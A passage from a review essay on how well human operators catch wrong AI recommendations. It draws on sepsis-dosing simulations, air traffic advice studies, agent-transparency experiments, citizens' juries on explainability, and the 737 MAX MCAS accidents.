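3. The physician chose the doses again and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the supposed AI's recommendations themselves. Each physician received six, two of them unsafe, with far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to give physicians some initial trust in the system. The researchers told physicians that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet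 tested it on new patients.

The four explanations were of kinds a real sepsis policy could provide. One used the action values to describe in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The other three gave, respectively, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples.

Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% CI 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (95% CI 21% to 37%). These physicians could clearly distinguish unsafe recommendations from safe ones.

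The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for unsafe recommendations. That figure also counts physicians who would have let an unsafe dose through but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would have rejected it. The assumption is reasonable, but the abstract compares the 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes requests for help. Physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure must be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often a physician both stopped the dose and asked for help.

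Several features of the experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. Physicians chose their own dose first, which is one of the forcing measures that reduced overreliance in the laboratory, and then had to answer a direct question about stopping the AI. They had no time pressure and no other patients. The errors were also extreme by design, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe doses. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93% of the judgements agreed with the researchers' own classification as safe or unsafe, so the 83% catch rate applies to errors that most specialists would recognise.

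Physicians who stop a dangerous dose can still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Most chose doses far from the dangerous recommendation, and those it influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion. But the stop rate alone would not show when a physician rejects an extreme dose and then gives a moderately excessive one.

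The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk a physician out of a correct decision. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. The experiment did not test the opposite situation, in which a nurse notices an error that the physician has missed. That situation may matter more in practice, because intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the dose.

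Each physician made only one decision per patient. On a real ward, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose may notice an hour later that the patient's blood pressure has responded badly and correct the dose. The study could not measure these later corrections, which could prevent much of the harm from a policy that acts every hour.

### Did the explanations help?

Every recommendation came with all four explanations, so the experiment had no comparison group without them. The physicians caught 83% of the errors, but it is unknown whether they would have caught more or fewer without the explanations.

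*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from glasses that recorded where physicians looked. The glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations drew an average of 94 and 75 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

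This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The average rose by a quarter, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. Most of the extra attention appears to have gone to the recommended doses, but attention to the explanations may or may not have increased. Physicians also did not look at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They had already examined both and chosen their own dose, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out without further checking.

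A second problem with the design is that the explanations for a given patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The same five inputs might accompany a sensible dose for one physician and a dangerous dose for another. The explanations therefore could not help physicians tell safe from unsafe advice, and physicians lost nothing by ignoring them. A real policy's explanations would usually change with the dose. Nagendran and colleagues kept the study's explanations the same because varying their quality would have required a larger experiment. They suggest one with six conditions, combining safe or unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations.

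That experiment would need many more physicians. If good explanations raised the catch rate from 83% to 92%, the researchers would need roughly 210 unsafe recommendations with explanations and 210 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two per physician, that is 105 physicians in each group, compared with 38 in the whole study.

Asking doctors what they think of the explanations would be cheaper but less informative. They rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations for any of the four types.

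### What these rates would mean on a real ward

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, which is more than any hospital would accept in a system it bought. A better system might make 50 unsafe recommendations in 1,000. At the rates seen in the simulation, physicians would stop 83% of these, or about 42, and let 8 through. They would also stop 29% of the 950 safe recommendations, adding about 276 needless stops. Only 13% of the 318 stops would be warranted.

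In the notation used earlier, where p is the share of wrong recommendations, c the catch rate and f the false-stop rate, the calculation is:

share of stops that are warranted = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, let through | Safe, stopped | Stops that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333, as in the study | 276 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 276 | 13% |
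| 10 | 8 | 2 | 287 | 3% |

Making the policy safer, for example by penalising dangerous doses in its rewards, reduces the number of unsafe doses that get through but barely changes the number of needless stops, which soon make up nearly all interventions. The harm from a needless stop depends on how good the doctor's own dose is. In this study, a dose counted as safe if specialists found it credible, and physicians chose widely different doses for the same patient, so replacing one credible dose with another may do little harm. But a hospital that bought the policy because it outperforms its doctors would lose that benefit in more than a quarter of cases.

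The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, though, since doctors would have less reason to check. If c fell to 60% and f to 5%, then among 1,000 recommendations with 50 unsafe ones, doctors would stop 30 of the unsafe ones and 48 of the safe ones. A larger share of stops would be warranted (39%), but 20 dangerous doses would get through instead of 8. A simulator study could measure this by having doctors work through many patients with only a few errors, but each doctor would need far more than an hour.

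### Air traffic advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers can check a recommendation more directly than doctors can, because they can measure whether two aircraft will stay far enough apart. Controllers still disagree about the best way to keep them apart. One may turn the first aircraft behind the second early, while another waits, turns the second aircraft, and leaves a wider gap. The European project MAHALO tested whether controllers respond better when advice resembles their own solutions, and when the display shows more of the reasoning behind it.

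*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports an experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 Italians and 14 Swedes. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and advised a new heading whenever two aircraft were on course to collide.

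The advice was of three kinds. Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, and group advice imitated those of the controllers as a group. Optimised advice came from an algorithm that a reinforcement learning program had tuned to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, without regard to the controllers' preferences.

The display also had three versions:

- The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading.
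- The second added a diagram of the aircraft's possible headings and speeds, with the ones that would cause a conflict in red.
- The third added a short text explaining the solution, including how far apart the two aircraft would be at their closest.

Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display for each of two conflicts. Two countries and two conflicts give four sets of results.

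| Measure | Effect of the source of the advice | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, rated 0 to 100 | Significant in three of the four sets, in different directions | No main effect; in the other set it depended on the source |
| Acceptance without changes | The nine combinations differed in three sets, mainly by source | No separate effect found |
| Understanding, rated 1 to 6 | The nine combinations differed in both Swedish sets, but no pair differed significantly | No separate effect found |
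| Workload, rated 0 to 100 | Significant in one set, with higher workload for less personal advice | No effect |

The abstract correctly reports main effects of personalisation, but controllers did not always prefer advice in their own style. In one of the Italian sets, they agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice, and usually accepted it unchanged. In one of the Swedish sets, they agreed with the optimised advice least. In Italy, this advice came early, with a turn of about 15 degrees and a gap of around 7 nautical miles. In Sweden, it came more than a minute later and was meant to leave a gap of about 10.5 miles, which was more than many controllers wanted. The personal advice was also imperfect, because the researchers had to construct it from only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every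 time.

More informative displays produced no significant main effect on any measure. The researchers had expected more favourable responses to the diagram and text, but responses tended to be less favourable. In the second Italian set, agreement with group advice rose as the display gave more information, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. Small effects could have gone undetected with 18 and 14 participants. In Sweden, controllers also mostly rated their understanding 5 or 6 out of 6 even when they saw only the line, which left little room for improvement.

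Westin and colleagues suggest a sensible reason for the lower agreement. When the display shows the planned distance between the aircraft, a controller who prefers a different distance can see the mismatch and change the heading. To check this, they split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual distance was to the one in the optimised advice. With the most informative display in the second Italian set, the median change to the advised distance was zero in the closer half and 2.6 miles in the other.

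If the researchers compared the two halves on every measure in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant differences, one of which goes against the suggested pattern. The explanation is plausible, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

MAHALO's researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the experiment cannot measure how often controllers catch errors. When a controller rejected or changed a recommended heading, it was usually a matter of preference and at worst a needless stop. The study therefore measures something close to the false-stop rate, which a design can lower in good or bad ways.

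Suppose controllers using the old display accept 80% of valid advice and 20% of wrong advice. With one new display, they accept 95% of valid advice and 20% of wrong advice. With another, they accept 95% of valid advice and 50% of wrong advice. The two new displays would look equally good in an experiment that contains only valid advice, although controllers accept two and a half times as much wrong advice with the second.

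Personalised advice could make errors harder to notice, though MAHALO did not test this. If a controller tends to overlook climbing aircraft, a program that copies the controller's solutions may learn to overlook them too. The controller would then see a familiar solution and have little reason to question it. Errors in optimised advice differ from the controller's own, so a disagreement between the controller and the advice can serve as a warning.

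The project's recommendations mainly concern acceptance. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) notes that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they would have solved the conflict differently. It reports the greatest benefits for personalised advice with little explanation, and concludes that explanations are not always necessary as long as the system is effective. But the purpose of oversight is to catch ineffective recommendations, and an operator can't know in advance which those are.

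They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. That may save time and reduce disagreement, but the physicians in the sepsis simulation had a dose in mind before they saw the advice, which probably helped them recognise extreme recommendations.

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explanations mainly for tasks without tight time limits, such as planning. Their recommendation draws partly on a second project, ARTIMATION, in which 11 controllers and 10 students resolved conflicts for an hour. They saw either the solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or a visual story of how the program reached its answer. The controllers were generally less optimistic than the students that these displays would improve performance. According to the guidelines, controllers in urgent situations generally prefer any workable solution to one they would have to spend time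 understanding.

### Do operators do better when they can see the reasoning?

Human-factors researchers have studied similar displays for longer, usually calling the subject agent transparency. An agent is software that acts or gives advice with some independence, and a transparent agent shows the operator its goals, reasoning and expected results. Many of these experiments do include wrong advice.

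The evidence as a whole favours transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, selected from 1,575 screened papers, on subjects including unmanned vehicles, air traffic and nuclear plants, though none on electricity grids. Transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), and it seldom increased workload. The benefits were clearest where people judged an agent's proposals or supervised its work. In one experiment with unmanned vehicles, people given more transparent advice accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones.

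A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), it found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also found that transparency makes people depend more on the software, which can raise accuracy without helping them catch more errors.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) separated the two effects. In the study, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on three criteria (travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle) and on hazards such as rain along the route. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was wrong in a quarter of the missions. In half of the missions, the display showed little more than how the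 program weighted the three criteria. In the other half, it also showed which hazards the program had considered and how each had changed its scores.

| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (catch rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Correct advice rejected (false-stop rate) | 14% | 9% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

With more information, participants were more accurate, faster and less burdened. They were better overall at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but only because they made fewer needless stops, and they caught almost exactly the same share of errors as with less information.

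This is surprising because the fuller display contained the evidence of each error. If the program had overlooked a storm, the storm appeared on the map but not in the program's calculation. Comparing the two should have been easier than redoing the calculation. In the maze experiments, a highlighted path that crossed a wall did help people catch errors. This may be because they could see the error in one place, while participants in the storm task had to check the map against the calculation to notice an omission.

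Some participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which made no overall difference to their accuracy. They caught 74% of errors when the program was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. If a dosing policy's action values are badly wrong for some rare doses, displaying its confidence could therefore make doctors less likely to catch the errors they most need to catch.

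The same laboratory tested what happens when errors become rarer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 participants received advice that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. With the less reliable program, a more detailed display stopped people from rejecting too much correct advice. With the more reliable program, it did not reduce how often they accepted wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who trust a program check its reasoning less, however clearly the display presents it. That fits the cost-benefit account from the maze studies and is a reason to expect a lower catch rate on a ward than in the sepsis simulation.

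Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people agree with the program more and catch fewer of its errors. But errors can be frequent in this research. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, the agent was wrong in three of every eight missions.

Pharmer and colleagues had participants steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of a program that recommended the wrong direction in 4 of 32 turns. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the program accounted for the navigation rules as well as distance and efficiency. They followed its advice more than participants in an earlier study and steered more safely. But the program in the earlier study did not account for the navigation rules, so the better results may be due to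 the advice rather than the explanation.

Their second experiment added the program's confidence to the display for half of the participants. This did not improve how well they followed the advice or how safely they steered.

### Navigators and nuclear operators

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used participants without professional experience of the task, so the few with professionals deserve more weight. In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload, according to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Navigators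 need to understand what such a system is planning to judge many of its manoeuvres, but interpreting a display is easier than noticing that the planned manoeuvre is wrong.

The most instructive results come from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, described in the review, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a simulated control room. In the first two, the displays showed what the automatic controls of individual components, such as valves, were doing, and the second also told operators why equipment had failed. The operators reported less workload in both, and better situation awareness in the second. According to the review, this kind of display also helps operators respond faster to faults and better detect deviations in the plant.

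In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and operators had to step in when it was interrupted. Separate screens listed the agent's past and current activities in detail. These screens did not help operators reach their goals, and operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of the other information.

The component displays put information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled, so an operator could look at both together. The separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant and towards the description of what the agent was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments also differ in other ways, so the position of the display may not explain the results. But the same risk exists at the bedside, where a doctor reading an explanation on a large screen is not looking at the patient.

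## Interviews, citizens' juries and accident investigations

Experiments can show how often operators stop a wrong recommendation, but seldom why. To learn about people's reasoning, researchers have asked professionals to think aloud while an AI advises them, and members of the public to debate how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Accident investigators have reconstructed what crews saw and did when automatic control failed in real use. These sources can't reliably show how often operators catch errors, because the cases are few and are not a random sample.

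### Thinking aloud about a sepsis dose

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud as they treated four recorded cases of sepsis. The advice they saw came from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had retrained on 18,143 patients, so it was a real policy's output, unlike the invented doses in the London simulation. The researchers chose moments when the policy disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

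Each clinician decided on one patient without the AI. For the other three, they saw:

- the recommended doses in words;
- the doses and a SHAP chart of the five measurements that contributed most to how the AI had classified the patient;
- the doses and a chart of five possible treatments, with the AI's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it for similar patients.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The gains from the treatment chart were slightly smaller and not significant. The paper's introduction says that explanations made clinicians more confident in their own decisions, but the displays made no significant difference to how clinicians rated their confidence in the treatment they had just chosen. Everyone saw the displays in the same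 order, so growing familiarity with the system may account for part of the gains.

Clinicians chose the same direction of treatment as the AI for both drugs about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. Those who had not seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time. With 24 decisions per display, those rates are 10 matches and 8, and the true rate behind the 42% could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. An explanation could have changed agreement considerably without the researchers detecting it.

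The recordings are more informative than the percentages. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected others; the advice influenced 18 of 36 decisions |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice or dismissed it; deferred to it in 3 of 9 decisions |
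| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice in all 6 decisions |

Negotiation was the most common pattern, and most experiments on advice can't record it. One clinician decided to start a vasopressor as the AI advised, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but would have tried fluids for a couple of hours first. Seniority didn't predict the pattern. Both clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were senior physicians.

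### Why clinicians rejected the advice

Some clinicians rejected a recommendation because the SHAP chart made no sense to them. One could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. The chart could not explain this because the researchers had applied SHAP to separate models of how the AI Clinician groups patients. It showed why the patient belonged to a group, but not why the AI Clinician recommended that dose for the group. A doctor can therefore reject a sound dose because the explanation, though accurate, is about a different step of the calculation.

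The treatment chart worked differently, by showing what other doctors had done for similar patients. One clinician who wanted to restart a vasopressor changed to fluids after seeing that few doctors had restarted one. Others distrusted this information, and three worried that it would steer novices towards common mistakes. The chart can help a doctor notice an unusual dose, but where usual practice is wrong, it encourages doctors to repeat the error.

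Many objections had nothing to do with explanations. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient first, such as by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Several found the doses odd. The policy's third level of fluid was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The developers had divided the recorded doses into groups with roughly equal numbers of doses, and patients had presumably received little fluid in most four-hour periods, so even the middle level was tiny.

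Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said about a recommendation to do so. Some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so this clinician may have either caught an error or refused a better treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues had no correct answer for these patients, so they could not tell which, and they did not calculate what share of the AI's errors clinicians caught.

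They also observed that clinicians' trust or scepticism towards the advice tended to be fixed, seldom varying with the type of patient. This makes errors hard to catch, because a clinician who is equally sceptical of every recommendation will reject sound ones along with wrong ones. However, the clinicians had only four patients and less than an hour to get to know the policy, and they might have learned where it was weak after a few months.

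### Air traffic controllers watching two agents

Air traffic controllers can judge a recommendation against a clearer standard. In Project Bluebird, the British air traffic service NATS works with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute on software agents that propose instructions for aircraft. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to comment while watching two of these agents run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and plans only its next instruction, while Falcon uses an optimisation method to plan for all the aircraft together, so neither agent is a neural policy.

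For both agents, the display circled the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limit where the selected aircraft can safely and efficiently go. Controllers used the circles to work out why Hawk was being too cautious. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. If the gap had been 10 nautical miles, the faster aircraft would have needed 25 minutes to close it to the 5-mile minimum. The controllers concluded that the slower aircraft had never been relevant.

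Controllers can easily check this kind of explanation because they already think in terms of relevant traffic. They can compare the agent's list with their own, and a missing circle might reveal an aircraft the agent has overlooked. However, the example the controllers gave was an unnecessary precaution. The students who supervised unmanned vehicles also caught no more errors when the display let them see what the program had missed.

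The circles on the display showed which traffic influenced Hawk's instructions, but not why Hawk failed to give an instruction the controllers expected. Hawk kept giving one aircraft headings when a competent controller would have returned it to its own navigation, and the controllers were baffled.

Falcon displayed a complete plan for each aircraft. Controllers found this useful but harder to interpret, because they had to take in the relevant traffic as well as the planned route of every other flight. The display showed more of the agent's reasoning, but controllers had to read more before they could tell whether the next instruction was sound.

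Knowing what an agent was doing did not make the controllers trust it. They judged agents by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a transparent, safe agent could still fall short. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Transparency gave the controllers good reason to distrust the agents, which is one of its purposes, but a developer who measured success by acceptance would have counted this as a failure. Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers only watched, so nobody knows whether the display would have helped them intervene in time.

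### What members of the public would give up for an explanation

Patients treated by a policy may value explanations differently from the doctors who supervise it. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses and discuss a public policy question before voting. The juries, of 18 people each, met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

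For each of four uses, the jurors chose between three fully automated systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but a person could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was as accurate as an expert, and people could find out which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Votes of the 36 jurors | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
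|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors emphasised saving lives and not wasting donated kidneys. They considered an explanation less urgent and noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. In recruitment and criminal justice, they wanted people to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and they worried more about biased data. Jurors also doubted that recruitment has a single correct answer, which makes accuracy less meaningful. The same doubt applies to many sepsis doses, but it did not come up in the medical scenarios.

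The jurors very strongly preferred accuracy in medicine, but their 36 votes were not independent, since they had spent a week talking to each other. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems for recruitment, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B. The witnesses for the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, whereas those for the other scenarios spoke for the organisations that would use the software. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the comparison.

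The jurors' general attitudes would have been a poor guide to these votes. When they applied, 23 of the 36 said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Most of those 23 must later have voted for the unexplained system in the medical scenarios. How a question is framed also matters in surveys of professionals. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues discuss, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked to accept lower accuracy in return.

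The choice put to the juries left out the main argument for giving explanations to operators. All three systems made decisions without human review, so an explanation could not help anyone stop an error before it reached the patient. A juror who wanted as few harmful decisions as possible should prefer an interpretable policy like the one in the invented example at the start, but the juries would have seen it only as the less accurate option. One juror raised the issue, warning that doctors would sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine that was almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation.

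The juries' votes are better evidence about explanations for the person affected by a decision. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a universal right to an explanation might not give the public what it wants, and that rules should differ between fields. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between recruitment software and medical devices.

### Automatic control that pilots had not been told about

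Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The accidents are evidence about people who have to correct automatic control they don't understand. They are not evidence about the reliability of learned policies, because engineers wrote MCAS's rules and it did not learn from data.

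MCAS acted on the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in both investigations, describes its original design in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. If either sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.
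2. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel.
3. If the measured angle was still too steep five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

MCAS used very simple rules that any pilot could have understood. It was opaque to the crews only because Boeing left those rules out of the flight manuals and the training. According to AIN's *Lion Air crash report cites failures Boeing FAA and crew* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that the missing guidance made it harder for crews to respond properly.

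Flight recorders show how three crews dealt with the fault, including the crew that had flown the Indonesian aircraft just before its last flight.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several nose-down movements, then cut power to the stabiliser motor; restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned | Landed, moving the stabiliser by hand |
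| Lion Air, accident flight | Countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then cut the power; apparently restored it about half a minute before impact | Crashed |

Besides the movement of the nose, the pilots had to deal with warnings set off by the same faulty reading. The stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. Each warning pointed to a different problem. The Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through three checklists.

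### What Boeing and the regulator assumed

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise unintended stabiliser movement, correct it at once, and follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions and let Boeing assume a response within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

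Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not experience the stick shaker or the conflicting alerts that a faulty sensor would also have triggered. The NTSB concluded that neither these tests nor Boeing's written analysis had examined how all of these effects together would affect pilots. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman as saying that the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

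These assumptions influenced how safe the equipment had to be. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classified unintended MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the classification determined which safety requirements applied. A high assumed catch rate can justify accepting more errors. Suppose a regulator tolerates one uncaught failure per million flights and assumes that crews catch 99% of failures. It will then accept a device that fails 100 times per million flights. If crews catch only half of those failures, 50 failures per million flights go uncaught.

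The sepsis simulator studies have a similar gap. In the London simulation, the unsafe recommendations were not caused by a fault elsewhere in the room. On a ward, a faulty blood pressure sensor could produce a wrong dose, set off an alarm, and put a false reading on the monitor that the doctor would use to check the dose.

### Would an explanation have saved the flights?

A message that the two angle sensors disagreed would have pointed the pilots to the faulty input, much as a feature ranking can reveal a mistyped body weight. AIN reports that the Indonesian investigators listed the lack of this alert as a contributing factor. But the pilots already had several alerts to interpret and could have missed another. The NTSB recommended systems that tell pilots which action to take first, which is more useful in an emergency than a fuller explanation of the fault.

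The Ethiopian accident also shows that information may not be enough. On 7 November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA described the repeated nose-down movements in an emergency directive and told pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches and used them after the second movement. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling the control column to stay level. Later they apparently restored power, and MCAS acted again.

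They had identified the right control and used it, which most experiments would count as catching the error. But switching off the automation did not undo what it had already done, so it did not put the aircraft in the kind of safe state that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. A doctor who stops a dosing policy after it has given a patient too much fluid for several hours faces a similar problem.

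Official investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew's response contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew's management of the flight and the airline's preparation also played a part. The NTSB (2022) explained that it published its comments itself because the Ethiopian report had left them out. Investigators can trace how a failure unfolded, but they cannot test whether a better-informed crew would have survived.

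One safe landing in three flights also cannot be used to estimate how often crews cope with such a fault. Two of the flights were investigated because they crashed, and the third because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. If other crews had dealt with a similar fault, their success might never have led to a published investigation.

### Reading records of overrides

Records from everyday use would avoid some of this selection because they include uneventful cases. Hospitals already use learned software that warns of sepsis, including Sepsis Watch and TREWS, which Sivaraman and colleagues say clinicians came to accept. But these systems leave the treatment to the doctor, so their records cannot show how doctors respond to a recommended dose. When Sivaraman and colleagues published their study, nobody had yet evaluated the AI Clinician prospectively in a hospital.

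The interviews suggest that override records for such a policy would be hard to interpret. Clinicians who negotiated accepted the advice on either fluids or vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. If a hospital counted partial acceptance as acceptance, this group's acceptance rate would be 39 percentage points higher than if it required agreement on both. Unless the record linked the two decisions, a doctor who gave fluids first and started the recommended vasopressor two hours later would also appear to have rejected the advice.

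Operators can also override most of a policy's errors and still not prevent a disaster. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands but never disabled the function that was producing them. A log that scored each command separately would show the crew stopping nearly all the errors. For a policy that acts repeatedly, a useful record would also show whether the operator dealt with the cause of the errors and what state the patient or aircraft was in by then.

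## Testing, verification and runtime limits as alternatives to explanation

Operators miss some errors with or without explanations, so developers and regulators also look for safeguards that don't depend on operators noticing errors. They can test whether a policy improves results, prove that it never takes certain actions, block dangerous actions as they arise, or examine the policy as they would a trainee. These methods don't require anyone to understand how the policy reaches its recommendations.

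### The drug analogy

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons, so it shouldn't reject a program just because it is opaque. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors to avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems, but calls London's point the best objection to that advice.

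London also argues that choosing a less accurate model for the sake of an explanation puts patients at risk. A convincing explanation can do harm. For a long time, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from breast cancer patients because a plausible theory suggested this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current methods can reliably explain decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough validation instead. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

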